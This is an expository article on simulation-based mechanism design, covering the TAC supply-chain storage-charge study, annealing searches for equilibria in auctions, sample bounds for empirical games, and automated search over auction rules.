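# Michael Wellman and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik on simulation-based mechanism design

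## The design problem and its first case, a supply-chain trading contest

Mechanism design is the part of economics and computer science that studies how to choose the rules of an auction, a market or a contest. The designer aims for rules that lead participants acting in their own interest to produce a desired outcome. These rules, called the mechanism, determine how the participants' actions translate into outcomes and payments. In the classical theory, the designer writes down what each participant earns under every combination of actions and derives good rules by proof. Simulation-based mechanism design is for markets that are too complex for anyone to write down these earnings, but that someone can still program and run.

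Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, who took a doctorate there in 2008, developed this approach with several co-authors between 2006 and 2012. Vorobeychik has been at Washington University in St. Louis since 2018, and the university's page *Yevgeniy Vorobeychik* lists incentive design and agent-based modeling among Vorobeychik's research fields. The work grew out of a longer Michigan program on estimating a game from simulations of a few candidate strategies. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) trace that idea to work around 2000 to 2002, which the Michigan group then developed over two decades. Much of this research used trading contests between computer programs as a test bed, as did the first study in mechanism design.

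### Games that exist only as simulators

In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone does. A strategy profile lists one strategy per player. A player's best response is the strategy that earns that player the most, given what the others play. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player plays a best response, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

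Most profiles are not equilibria, and regret measures how far they fall short. For a profile s it is the most that any single player could gain by switching:

ε(s) = max over players i and strategies s′ᵢ of [uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)]

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff and s₋ᵢ denotes everyone else's strategies. Regret is zero exactly at an equilibrium. A profile with regret of at most ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium. This approximate version matters below because an analyst with noisy data can rarely expect to find an exact equilibrium.

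Auctions are more complicated because each bidder has private information, such as how much the item is worth to them. Game theorists call this information the player's type. A strategy must specify an action for every type the player might have. In the corresponding equilibrium, called Bayes-Nash, each player does as well as possible on average over the types the others might have.

In a simulation-based game, analysts know the payoffs only through noisy samples from a simulator. *Simulation-Based Game Theoretic Analysis of Keyword Auctions with Low-Dimensional Bidding Strategies* (2012) defines such a game formally. It keeps the usual players, actions and types but replaces the payoff function with an oracle that takes everyone's strategies and returns an unbiased sample of the payoffs. Because chance affects each sample, the analyst runs the same strategy profile repeatedly and averages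 the results. The model built from these averages is called the empirical game. It can be wrong for reasons other than sampling error. Wellman and colleagues point out that the simulator may only approximate the real situation, and that the empirical game usually covers a small part of the strategies the simulator allows.

### The designer moves first

Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman, in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, describe the design problem as a game in two stages. The designer first fixes a mechanism parameter θ, a number (or several numbers) in the rules, such as a storage charge or an auction's reserve price. All the participants see θ and then choose their strategies simultaneously. So each value of θ creates a game of its own among the participants, the induced game:

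Γθ = [I, {Sᵢ}, {uᵢ(s, θ)}]

I is the set of players, Sᵢ the strategies open to player i, and uᵢ(s, θ) what player i earns from profile s under rules θ. The designer has a function W that scores outcomes by whatever the designer cares about, and looks for the θ that maximizes

W(s*(θ), θ)

where s*(θ) is the equilibrium play that θ induces. The difficulty sits almost entirely in s*(θ). The designer controls θ but can only predict s*, and a change in the rules that looks helpful with behavior held fixed may look quite different once the participants have adjusted to it.

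An induced game may also have several equilibria, so W(s*(θ), θ) has no single value until the designer decides how to treat them. Kiekintveld and colleagues define it as the lowest value of W over all the equilibria of Γθ. They allow the expected value instead if the designer has some idea of how likely each equilibrium is, perhaps from a model of how populations of players adapt over time. For infinite games with no equilibrium, they use the profiles with the least regret instead.

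Whether a designer judges by the worst case or the average can change which design they choose. Suppose that under one storage charge the participants might settle on buying either 10% or 50% of the available supply early, and that under another they always buy 40%. A designer who wants little early buying picks the second charge when judging by the worst case, but the first when taking the average with both equilibria equally likely.

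In practice, the designer has only a sample of the equilibria. The keyword-auction study judges each design by its average over a set of estimated equilibria. Worst-case judgments are harder to estimate than they look. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) notes that even when every estimated payoff is within a small error of the truth, the worst equilibrium of the estimated game can be arbitrarily better or worse than that of the real one. If each player would lose only a dollar by leaving a terrible equilibrium, a two-dollar payoff error can remove it from the estimated game, and the designer will then approve rules that permit it.

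### The contest and its first-day rush

The Trading Agent Competition is a tournament in which research groups enter automated trading programs. Kiekintveld and Reeves (2004) report in *Trading Agent Competition Demo* that it had run every year since 2000 and that a team at the Swedish Institute of Computer Science ran the 2004 edition. The competition added a supply-chain scenario, TAC/SCM, in 2003. In this scenario, six agents compete as PC manufacturers, ordering components from suppliers, assembling PCs and bidding for customers' orders.

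During the early rounds in 2003, entrants noticed that it was profitable to order huge quantities of components on the first day, "day 0", when suppliers had all their capacity free and prices were lowest. By the end of the seeding rounds, most agents did so, before they had any information about customer demand. When demand turned out low, every agent could lose money. In one semi-final heat, all the agents bought aggressively and their average profit was negative. A later analysis of that tournament, summarized by Kiekintveld and colleagues, found that the rush was still rational. It also found that an agent that blocked the others' first-day orders could raise profits for the whole field by moving everyone out of a bad equilibrium.

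Apart from the losses, the organizers disliked first-day buying because it crowded out the research problems the contest was meant to pose, such as factory scheduling and managing stock as news about demand came in. And because suppliers considered requests in random order, luck on day 0 strongly affected who won. So for 2004 the organizers changed the suppliers' pricing, divided the customer market into segments and added a charge for storing inventory. First-day buying stayed very high in the qualifying round, and the organizers then raised the storage charge fivefold for the remaining rounds. In games where no agent used a blocking strategy, the number of components ordered through day-0 requests ended up 14% higher than in 2003.

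The storage charge was substantial. In the final round, the winner, FreeAgent, averaged $18.1 million per game in sales revenue above component costs, and paid $7.1 million of that for storage. UMTac-04, which finished third, paid more than half its margin. Either the entrants were making an expensive mistake, or buying early was still the best response under the new rules. It is impossible to tell which from the tournament records without working out what well-chosen strategies would look like at each level of the charge.

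### Six multipliers, five charges

Kiekintveld and colleagues treated the storage charge as θ and set out to estimate how much early buying each value would induce in equilibrium. Let φ(s) be the sum of the six agents' day-0 purchases under profile s. The designer's objective, W, equals 1 if φ(s) is at most an acceptable level α in every equilibrium s, and 0 otherwise.

A full TAC/SCM strategy is a large computer program, so nobody can enumerate all the possible strategies. The researchers therefore used their own entry, Deep Maize, and varied only the multiplier on its day-0 requests. Each player chose a multiplier of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5. A multiplier of 1 corresponded to requesting 11,800 components for each combination of supplier and product. Players in this reduced game have no types, and the rest of the program handles whatever happens after they choose a multiplier.

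Even this small game is too big to simulate in full. All six players run the same program, so a profile's payoffs depend only on how many players choose each multiplier. This reduces the 6⁶ = 46,656 ordered profiles to C(11, 6) = 462, the number of ways to distribute six players over six multipliers. The researchers looked at storage charges of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200% a year, and each charge creates a separate game, which makes 2,310 profiles in total. Each profile needs several runs to average out the noise. The researchers played 2,670 games over six months and covered about 10% of the profiles. At that pace, covering all of them would have taken around five years.

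They filled the gap in two ways. One was to learn the payoff function. For each storage charge they drew 10 profiles at random, played each of them 5 to 10 times, and fitted a model that predicts payoffs for the profiles they had not played. They tried three kinds of model:

- Quadratic regression fits one curved surface to all the data.
- Locally weighted averaging predicts a payoff as the mean of the sampled payoffs, with closer samples counting for more.
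- Locally weighted linear regression fits a flat surface around each point, again giving nearby samples more weight.

They could compute the equilibria of the quadratic model directly. For the other two models, they ran replicator dynamics on a discrete version of the learned game. In this process, borrowed from evolutionary biology, strategies that earn more than average spread through a population. Ten profiles out of 462 is little data for any of these models, so the results depend heavily on the shape of the fitted surface.

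The other way was a directed search that used only profiles the researchers had already simulated. For any such profile, they could compare a player's payoff with what that player would have earned by switching strategies, if they had also simulated the resulting profile. The largest gain found is the profile's ε-bound. Their "best-first" search picks the profile with the lowest bound so far and simulates an untried deviation from it. If the deviation is profitable, the bound rises and the search turns to another candidate, but the profile remains a candidate if no deviation from it is profitable.

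Testing the profile in which all six agents choose 0.6 takes only five more profiles, because one player can deviate from it in only five ways. A profile with six different multipliers has thirty such neighbors. Until the search has tried every deviation from a profile, the ε-bound can only understate the true regret (leaving noise aside), since an untried deviation may yield a higher payoff than any of the tried ones. The researchers acknowledge that the search also cannot rule out other equilibria among profiles it never reached. In *Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games*, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008) later turned to search methods that converge on an equilibrium as sampling continues.

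After 12 to 32 rounds of search per storage charge, the researchers took the profiles with ε-bounds below $2.5 million and recorded the smallest and largest total purchases among them. That tolerance is generous, given that less than $4 million separated first place from third in the 2004 final. A player in one of these "stable" profiles might still have had a strong reason to change strategy. The ranges that follow probably contain equilibrium play, but they are not exact solutions.

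### What the simulations predicted

Every method predicted that higher storage charges would reduce early buying, as the organizers had expected, but not by enough. At 100%, the average charge in the tournament, predictions for the six agents' combined multipliers ranged from about 3.0 to about 4.5. A total of 3.0 means that suppliers would be expected to commit a third of their capacity for the entire game on the first day, and 4.5 means about half.

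So heavy first-day buying was a reasonable response to the 2004 rules, and the entrants had not simply failed to notice the new charge. The agreement between the regressions and the search lends this conclusion some support because the two methods have different weaknesses. The regressions can produce false payoff estimates where there are no data, and the search can miss whole regions of the strategy space. But the methods are not independent, since both use the same restricted strategies and the search started from the same random profiles that trained the regressions.

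The entrants bought somewhat more than the highest estimate. The storage charge would have been inadequate even without this excess, because the predicted purchases were already far larger than the organizers wanted. The model supports the claim that rational agents would buy a lot on day 0, but it does not explain the excess or show that buying as much as the entrants did was rational.

The researchers also tested whether a higher storage charge would work. They set a lenient target, a total below 2.0, which they still considered too high for a good contest. They extended the upper edge of the search results in a straight line, and it crossed 2.0 at a charge of 320%. When they simulated that charge, the estimated range was 2.7 to 3.3, only slightly below the range for 200%, and the agents almost always lost money.

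The effect of the charge had flattened out, so a designer who relied on the earlier trend would have adopted a rule that caused the participants to lose money and still missed the target. Even if a charge of 400% or 500% had met the target, it would not have improved the contest, because profits were already negative and losses for nearly everyone are no better than a first-day rush.

### What one multiplier leaves out

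The conclusion holds for agents that differ from Deep Maize only in how much they order on day 0. In the final round of 2004, FreeAgent used a strategy that no value of the multiplier can represent. It ordered 61% of its processors for the game on day 0. It also requested every other kind of component that day, but only to block its rivals, and ordered none of them until later, when prices were high. Processors make up about half the component cost of a PC, so FreeAgent had secured the expensive part cheaply while disrupting everyone else's supply. It won with an average score of $10.3 million. Deep Maize was left with unsold processors and too few of the other parts, and lost $5.1 million a game.

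A single multiplier scales requests for processors and for everything else together, so the simulated players could neither block in this way nor respond to it. They also couldn't move their big orders to day 1, as several finalists did when they were blocked. An equilibrium among the six multipliers is therefore an equilibrium only as long as players have no other strategies. The missing strategies could push the answer in either direction. Blocking reduces the first-day purchases of the agents it hits, while a cleverer way of buying early might make the rush worse. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, by Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, later widened the strategy set by using whole agents from the 2005 and 2006 tournaments in place of variants of one program. The problem of strategies missing from the model also arises when designing for other kinds of real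 agents.

The restriction matters less than it might seem for the organizers' question, which was whether the storage charge could stop the rush. The agents in this family could have cut their early orders to nothing at any time, yet the charge did not bring the rush down to an acceptable level at any setting tried. Overturning that result would require a strategy that makes early buying unattractive to the other agents at a storage charge they can afford. FreeAgent's block comes closest, but it worked by taking up the suppliers' attention, which has little to do with the cost of storage.

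### From one contest to a general method

In *Empirical Mechanism Design*, Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006) turned the exercise into a general method, which they named empirical mechanism design. It consists of choosing θ by estimating equilibrium play in the empirical games that different settings induce. They illustrated it with the supply-chain contest and also concluded that no reasonable setting of the parameter would have been likely to achieve the desired effect. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) describes their result as a trade-off, since none of the storage costs in five induced games deterred the initial buying without sacrificing the agents' profitability.

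The 2006 paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the estimate of the best parameter setting is consistent, which means that it converges on the truly optimal setting as the simulation data grow without limit. The conditions are needed because the estimate depends on the set of equilibria. The average payoff of any one profile settles down with enough runs, but the set of equilibria can change abruptly when payoffs change by a tiny amount, as in the example of the equilibrium that depends on a single dollar. The designer can therefore rank the settings wrongly even when every payoff estimate is nearly right.

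Consistency also describes only what happens as the number of samples grows without bound, so it gives no margin of error for a designer who has 2,670 games. The optimum is also that of the simulated game, with whatever strategies the analyst included. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2020) addressed the first of these gaps in *Empirical Mechanism Design*. They assume that agents play approximate equilibria and that the designer chooses from a finite set of settings. They then prove "probably approximately correct" guarantees, meaning that after a finite number of samples, the chosen setting is within a stated distance of the best one with a stated probability.

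## Estimating how agents will respond to given rules

To compare candidate rules, a designer needs s*(θ), the equilibrium play under each setting θ. Each simulated player in the supply-chain contest had only six strategies, but a bidder in an auction has infinitely many, because a bid can be any amount and can depend on the bidder's value in any way. Vorobeychik and Wellman built their 2008 search methods for games with infinitely many strategies. The methods take a simulator with noisy payoffs and return a strategy profile with low regret. Each run of the search holds the rules fixed, so it deals with a single induced game.

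### A two-bidder auction solved by hand

A small auction with a known solution shows what the search has to find. Two bidders want one item. Each knows their own value t for it, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and independent of the other's. The auction is first-price, meaning the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid.

Suppose the rival always bids k times their value. A bid b of at most k then wins with probability b/k, so a bidder with value t expects to earn

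(t − b) · b/k

This is largest at b = t/2, whatever k is, as long as t/2 is no more than k. If both bidders bid half their value, neither can gain by changing, so t/2 is the equilibrium bid. Each bidder then earns 1/6 on average.

Truthful bidding (k = 1) earns nothing, because the winner pays exactly what the item is worth to them. A bidder with value t who bids t/2 instead wins with probability t/2 and keeps t/2, for an expected profit of t²/4. Averaged over all values of t, this profit is 1/12, which is the regret of truthful bidding.

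The best response stops being a straight line when k is below 1/2. The rival then never bids more than k, so a bid of k always wins and anything higher wastes money. Bidders with values up to 2k should still bid t/2, but those with higher values should bid k.

### Reducing a strategy to two numbers

A strategy in this auction is a function from values to bids, and a computer cannot search all such functions. Vorobeychik and Wellman therefore restrict each player to a family of functions described by a few numbers. For single-item auctions they use straight lines, bid = mt + c, and search over the slope m and the intercept c. This family contains the equilibrium above (m = 1/2, c = 0), but not the best response to a low-bidding rival, because the graph of that response bends.

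As with the six multipliers, an equilibrium among linear bidding rules may no longer be one when agents can use other strategies, such as a curved bidding rule. The analyst has to choose a family of strategies that contains good responses, and the paper acknowledges that harder problems will probably need families designed by hand from knowledge of the game.

### Annealing inside annealing

The inner loop looks for one player's best response. It uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts worse candidates, and does so less often as it proceeds:

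1. Fix the other players' strategies and start from any strategy for this player.
2. Draw a random candidate strategy.
3. Simulate the current strategy and the candidate against the others several times, and average the payoffs.
4. Switch to the candidate if its average is at least as high. If it is lower by an amount d, switch anyway with probability exp(−d/T).
5. Lower T, which is called the temperature, and go back to step 2.

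A candidate that looks 0.05 worse has a 37% chance of acceptance when T is 0.05, and less than 1% when T is 0.01. Accepting worse candidates early on lets the search leave a minor peak and find a higher one. It also lets the search move away from a strategy it accepted because of a lucky sample.

The inner loop estimates the most each player could earn against the others, and the method computes the profile's regret from these estimates. The outer loop uses annealing to search whole profiles for one with low regret. It proposes a random new profile, runs the inner loop to estimate regret at both the new and current profiles, and moves to the new one if its regret is lower. If its regret is higher, the loop moves with a probability given by the same exponential rule.

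The estimated gain from deviating can be too low if the search misses deviations, as in the best-first search, but choosing a strategy for its high sampled payoff tends to make the estimate too high.

Vorobeychik and Wellman prove that the regret of the profiles the method visits converges in probability to the lowest regret available in the restricted strategy space. If that space contains an equilibrium, the regret goes to zero. The proof needs several conditions:

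- Each player's strategies form a closed and bounded set, and payoffs vary continuously across it.
- Random proposals can land near any strategy, and the best strategies are not isolated points that random draws would never come near.
- The temperatures in both loops fall to zero.
- The errors in estimated payoffs and regrets shrink faster than the temperatures, so the search must simulate more heavily as it cools.

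Auctions may not meet the continuity condition, because a tiny increase in a bid can turn a loss into a win. Averaging over the rival's possible values smooths out that jump in most cases, but not if the rival bids the same amount whatever their value.

### Repeated best response

A simpler method uses only the inner loop. It starts with everyone playing the same strategy, finds a best response to it, has everyone adopt that response, and repeats. Each step requires one inner search, and if the strategy stops changing, it is an equilibrium. But the process may never converge. In rock-paper-scissors, it would cycle through rock, paper, and scissors forever. Convergence is guaranteed only for special classes of games, such as congestion games, in which a player's payoff depends on how many others use the same facilities.

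In *Strategic Analysis with Simulation-Based Games*, Vorobeychik (2011) described a modification of the basic process that offers a partial remedy with little extra computation. Finding a best response to a profile also gives that profile's estimated regret, so the analyst can record the regret at every step and return the profile with the lowest at the end. The process can still cycle, but the analyst no longer has to accept whichever profile it stopped at.

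### What the 2008 experiments found

Vorobeychik and Wellman tested these methods with two and five bidders in first-price auctions, Vickrey auctions (in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so truthful bidding is a best response) and one other auction format. Each best-response search ran 150 iterations of 5,000 payoff queries, and the 750,000 queries together took under four seconds.

They compared two ways of finding the best line. The direct method uses simulated annealing to search over m and c. The regression method draws a sample of values, finds the best bid for each one separately, and fits a line through those bids.

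Regression minimizes the distance to the best bids, while the direct method maximizes profit, so the two can give different lines. In the two-bidder example, the exact best response to a rival who bids t/4 earns 0.292 on average. A regression through the exact best bids gives the line t/4 + 1/16, which earns 0.277. The most profitable line is close to 0.2t + 0.09 and earns 0.278, so almost all of the regression's loss comes from restricting the strategy to a line.

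In the experiments, regression usually did better when the true best response was linear, and the direct method did at least as well when it was not. The direct method did much better in two-bidder auctions with a reserve price, the minimum the seller will accept. One likely reason is that a bidder whose value is below the reserve earns zero from any losing bid, so the search for that bidder's best bid returns an arbitrary number, which the regression then uses to fit its line. For whole equilibria, each method did better in some auctions. Vorobeychik and Wellman recommend the direct method for a new problem, but note that regression held up better when they allowed few iterations.

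Annealing generally beat stochastic approximation, a method that estimates the slope of the payoff function from nearby samples and moves uphill. In some cases, annealing's regret was less than a tenth as high. Wellman and Vorobeychik's explanation is that stochastic approximation uses many of its samples to estimate slopes and searches only locally.

The authors also tried a first-price auction of two items in which bidders value the pair at more than the sum of the two items' separate values. They described each strategy with three multipliers, one for each item and one for the extra value of the pair. Repeated best response settled within five rounds, but they could measure regret only against other strategies in the same three-parameter family.

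Repeated best response also beat the provably convergent method in the five-bidder first-price auction, the only game in which the paper compares the two. But that game is unusually favorable to repeated best response. The equilibrium bid is 4t/5, which, by the same reasoning as above, is also the exact best response to truthful bidding. A perfect best response therefore reaches the equilibrium in one step from truthful bidding, which is where the paper's other equilibrium experiments started. The result shows that the convergent method is slow, but it is weak evidence that repeated best response will work in games where best responses cycle.

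### When each simulation is expensive

Running 750,000 queries is realistic only with a fast simulator. One supply-chain game took nearly an hour, so the same search would have needed more than 80 years of computing. In *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games* (2008), Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman asked which profiles to simulate when each run is slow and there are few strategies.

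They first compared two search methods, assuming that one run reveals a profile's exact payoffs. One was the best-first search from the supply-chain study, and the other follows best responses and keeps a list of profiles not to revisit. In random games with five players and ten strategies each, the best-first search examined 37% of the profiles on average before confirming an equilibrium, compared with 42% for the other method. The best-first search also confirmed nearly stable profiles much earlier, which matters more to an analyst who won't have time to finish the search.

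For noisy payoffs, they proposed information-gain search. It keeps a running estimate of how likely each profile is to have the lowest regret, and next samples the profile where new data should change those estimates most. It beat the existing benchmark on a 35-profile version of the supply-chain game with artificial noise, but when the noise was large, the best-first search with a fixed 30 samples per profile did about as well.

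### How much to trust an estimated equilibrium

In *Probabilistic analysis of simulation-based games*, Vorobeychik studied what an analyst can conclude from both unlimited and limited data. As the data grows in a finite game, the estimated regrets converge to the true ones across all profiles at once, and the estimated equilibria converge to a subset of the true equilibria. A designer can therefore miss a true equilibrium however much data there is, because noise can remove one in which a player is exactly indifferent between two strategies.

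The same work derives probabilistic bounds on the quality of an estimated equilibrium. Some hold for any noise distribution, and others assume normally distributed errors. Vorobeychik extends the bounds to infinite games by assuming that payoffs are Lipschitz continuous, meaning they change no faster than a fixed rate as strategies change.

Later researchers sought guarantees that cover every equilibrium, which suit a designer who judges rules by their worst one. Areyan Viqueira, Greenwald and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Simulation-Based Games from Data*, set out to estimate all the payoffs of a game to a uniform accuracy from finitely many samples. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, then proved that if every estimated payoff is within ε of the truth, every true equilibrium has regret of at most 2ε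 in the estimated game, and every profile with regret of at most 2ε in the estimated game has regret of at most 4ε in the true one. These bounds hold because regret is a difference between two payoffs, each off by at most ε, so it is off by at most 2ε.

A standard inequality gives the number of samples. Suppose the payoffs span a range c and the game has N of them (players times profiles). With m samples of each profile, every estimate is within

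ε = c · √(ln(2N/δ) / 2m)

of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. A game with two players and 30 strategies each has 900 profiles and 1,800 payoffs. For an accuracy of 1% of the payoff range with 95% confidence, it needs about 56,000 samples per profile, or 50 million runs. Halving ε quadruples the bill.

Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald reduced the number of samples needed in two ways. They used the measured variance instead of the range where the noise is small, and they stopped sampling strategies once the data ruled them out of any equilibrium. In their largest congestion games, this pruning cut the samples from 30.5 million to 16.5 million for the same target accuracy. In the smallest games, pruning more than doubled the number of samples, since there was little to prune.

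These guarantees require a finite list of profiles, so they do not cover the continuous strategies of the 2008 paper. Marchesi, Trovò and Gatti (2020) obtained guarantees for infinite strategy spaces, but these apply to maximin strategies, which maximize a player's worst-case payoff, and rely on statistical assumptions about how smooth the payoffs are.

A designer also wants to know how good the outcomes are. In *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022), Cousins, Mishra and colleagues extended the approach to any property whose change is at most proportional to the change in payoffs, including several measures of social welfare. An analyst can therefore reliably estimate the welfare of a given strategy profile, but still not the welfare of the worst equilibrium.

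### Strategies as neural networks

The 2008 methods depend on a person choosing a good family of strategies. That is hard when a bidder has a separate value for each of ten items and must submit ten bids. Li and Wellman (2021), in *Evolution Strategies for Approximate Solution of Bayesian Games*, used a neural network as the strategy, with the bidder's values as input and the bids as output. The network has over a thousand adjustable weights and can represent almost any bidding rule.

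Li and Wellman kept the two loops and replaced annealing with natural evolution strategies. This technique shifts all the weights by a small random amount in one direction and then the other, compares the two payoffs, and moves the weights toward the side with the higher payoff. They call the result a "high-dimensional generalization" of the convergent 2008 method. It recovered the known equilibria of first-price and second-price auctions without a built-in assumption that they were linear. It did not reproduce the known solution for all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids.

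Repeated best response did poorly in nearly all the auctions with 5, 10 or 15 bidders and an equal number of goods. It tended to cycle and did not clearly improve on its starting strategy, contrary to the 2008 result. With five bidders and five identical goods, where a bidder's first unit is worth up to 128, its final regret was 49.7, compared with 7.6 for the two-loop method. Both figures measure regret only against strategies generated in the experiments, so the true values may be higher.

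Li and Wellman also looked for mixed equilibria, in which players choose among strategies at random. The 2008 search covered only single, fixed strategies, and some games have no equilibrium of that kind. Li and Wellman's procedure computes an equilibrium mixture over a set of networks, trains a new network to beat that mixture, adds it to the set and repeats. The mixtures were more stable than the two-loop solutions in a scheduling auction where bidders needed several slots to finish a job, but less stable in the auctions of identical goods.

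These methods need more computation as the number of players grows, because the usual approach perturbs one player's network at a time and simulates the game again for each. In *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient*, Martin and Sandholm (2024) perturb every player's network at once. One run of the simulator returns every player's payoff, and the effects of the other players' random changes cancel out on average. The number of payoff evaluations per step therefore does not grow with the number of players.

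Another weakness of the nested loops is that the inner search starts over for every profile. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2025) train an additional network that takes the current profile as input and outputs a good response for each player. It trains alongside the strategies, and because it can store different responses to different profiles, players need not relearn an old response whenever an opponent changes strategy. An alternative version keeps ten candidate responses per player. In two small games, one of them a three-player version of matching pennies, both versions converged while every earlier method Martin and Sandholm tested diverged.

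Martin and Sandholm ran the 2025 tests on simple matrix games, small poker variants, security games and image generators, so the auction results still depend on the earlier methods. The trained responder can also miss profitable deviations, as the 2008 inner loop could.

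## Searching for the best settings of the rules

The organizers of the supply-chain contest had one number to set, so the researchers could try five values of it. When θ consists of several numbers that can each take any value in a range, nobody can solve every induced game, and the designer needs a way to choose which settings to try. Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman (2012), in *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, describe a procedure for this that they first presented in 2007:

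1. Propose a candidate θ.
2. Find an approximate equilibrium of the induced game Γθ.
3. Use that equilibrium to score the designer's objective and check any constraints.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps and return the best design found.

Simulated annealing generates the candidate rule settings, as it did for strategies. In the harder tests, the researchers ran it from five random starting points and then once more from the best result.

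For step 2 they used a solver that Reeves and Wellman published in 2004. It computes a player's best response in certain two-player games with piecewise linear payoffs (made up of straight-line segments). Applying it repeatedly often leads to an equilibrium. The solver works from a formula for the payoffs, so the method samples only the players' private values. These experiments therefore test the search over rules under easier conditions than the supply-chain study, where every payoff came from a slow simulator.

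The method judges each θ by the single equilibrium the solver finds, not by the worst one. Vorobeychik and colleagues justify this by assuming that the designer can recommend an equilibrium to the participants, none of whom would gain by deviating from it alone. If the best responses don't converge, the solver has no equilibrium for the designer to recommend. In an earlier version of the work, *Automated Mechanism Design in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2007), Vorobeychik and Reeves considered using the last best response as the prediction anyway, but chose the more cautious option of rejecting the setting.

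### Why truthful rules are not enough

Much of the classical theory covers only truthful mechanisms, in which reporting one's real value is an equilibrium. The revelation principle justifies this restriction. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, we can give each participant a proxy that plays the equilibrium strategy for whatever value they report. Lying to the proxy cannot help, because it amounts to deviating from the equilibrium. The mechanism with proxies is therefore truthful and produces the same outcomes as the original.

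But designers cannot always add proxies. Law or existing software may fix the form of the rules and leave only a few numbers to choose. For example, if only a first-price auction is permitted, the designer cannot choose a truthful mechanism.

The shared-good auction is a less trivial example. Two people have to decide which of them gets something they both want, such as the bigger bedroom in a shared apartment. Each submits a bid. The higher bidder gets the room and pays the other person h times the winning bid plus k times the losing bid, where h and k are between 0 and 1. If values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, this is an equilibrium bid for a person with value t:

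s(t) = t / (3(h + k)) + k / (6(h + k)²)

Setting h = 1/3 and k = 0 gives s(t) = t, so that design is truthful. A direct check confirms it. Against a truthful rival, a bid of b wins with probability b and leaves the winner with t − b/3. Losing brings in a third of the rival's bid, which adds (1 − b²)/6 on average. The total is

b(t − b/3) + (1 − b²)/6

and its slope in b is t − b, so the best bid is t. Vorobeychik and colleagues prove that no other choice of h and k is truthful.

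Now suppose the designer wants a fair split and tries to minimize the gap between the winner's average payoff and the loser's. In equilibrium that gap is

(2h + k) / (9(h + k))

The truthful design leaves a gap of 2/9, because the winner averages 4/9 and the loser 2/9. Any design with h = 0 and k above 0 halves the gap to 1/9. The search used neither this formula nor the equilibrium bid, and it reached h = 0 and k = 1 from every starting point the researchers tried.

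Under that design the loser receives their own bid, so people who expect to lose have a reason to bid high, which moves money toward the loser. In equilibrium, someone who values the room at t bids t/3 + 1/6, so even a person who places no value on it bids 1/6.

The revelation principle still holds in the wider space of all mechanisms. With proxies, the rule becomes "the winner pays a third of the loser's reported value, plus 1/6", which is truthful and has the same gap of 1/9. But this rule lies outside the design space, because no choice of h and k produces the fixed 1/6. The 1/6 is also correct only for values between 0 and 1. Vorobeychik and Reeves argue that the rules of a proper auction should not depend on what the designer believes about the bidders' values.

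A second fairness objective, which has no convenient formula, takes the absolute difference between winner and loser in each auction before averaging, so that auctions favoring the loser no longer cancel out those favoring the winner. The truthful design scores about 0.22. Two searches ended at (h = 0.49, k = 1) and (h = 0.29, k = 0.83). Both settings scored 0.176, and a much finer exploration found nothing better. They are more similar than they look because only the ratio of h to k matters; doubling both halves the bids and leaves every payment unchanged.

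### Checking constraints by sampling

Designers often have requirements as well as objectives. A common requirement is individual rationality, which means that no participant expects to lose by taking part. It has to hold for every type of participant, but nobody can check every type when there are infinitely many. Vorobeychik and colleagues therefore require only that it hold for most types, and they test this on a random sample of types.

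Suppose all n sampled types pass. If every possible violation rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that more than a share p of types violate the constraint is (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. For this to be at most α, the sample needs at least

n = log α / log(1 − p) − 1

types. The researchers used 50. Setting (1 − p)⁵¹ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.057, so they could be 95% confident that the constraint held for about 94% of types. Covering 99% of types with the same confidence would take 298 samples.

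Each test is noisy too, because a type's expected payoff is an average over sampled values of the rival. With 50 tests per candidate, one unlucky average could easily cause a good design to be rejected. The researchers therefore allowed a small tolerance and threw out a few of the lowest estimates in each group of types. Throwing out estimates weakens the guarantee somewhat, since the formula assumes that no sampled type fails. The 95% figure also applies to each candidate separately, so a search that tests many candidates is more likely to accept at least one bad one.

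In these auctions, a small violation of individual rationality does little harm because the designer can repair it afterwards. Paying every participant a flat sum equal to the worst-off type's expected loss fixes the violation without changing anyone's incentives. During the search, though, any setting that fails a constraint, even narrowly, gets a score of minus infinity.

### Seven parameters

The harder tests again had two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the auction had seven numbers to set, each also between 0 and 1. One is the probability q that the higher bidder gets the item; otherwise the lower bidder gets it. The other six set the payments. Each bidder pays a multiple of their own bid, plus a multiple of the rival's bid, plus a fixed charge, with separate numbers for the winner and the loser.

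The best truthful designs in this space, including the Vickrey auction, earn the seller 1/3. The search for the design with the highest revenue ended at one that earns about 0.30. Its equilibrium bids are 0.72t − 0.73, which is negative for every bidder, and they act as rebates against large fixed charges. The loser also pays, and on average pays more (0.17) than the winner (0.13).

Vorobeychik and colleagues left open whether some untruthful design in the space could earn more than 1/3. A result in the economist Roger Myerson's 1981 paper on revenue-maximizing auctions implies that none can. With these values and individually rational rules, expected revenue is at most the average of 2t − 1, where t is the value of whoever receives the item. Every design in the space always allocates the item, so this bound is highest when the higher-value bidder gets it. That bidder's value averages 2/3,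 so expected revenue is at most 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3.

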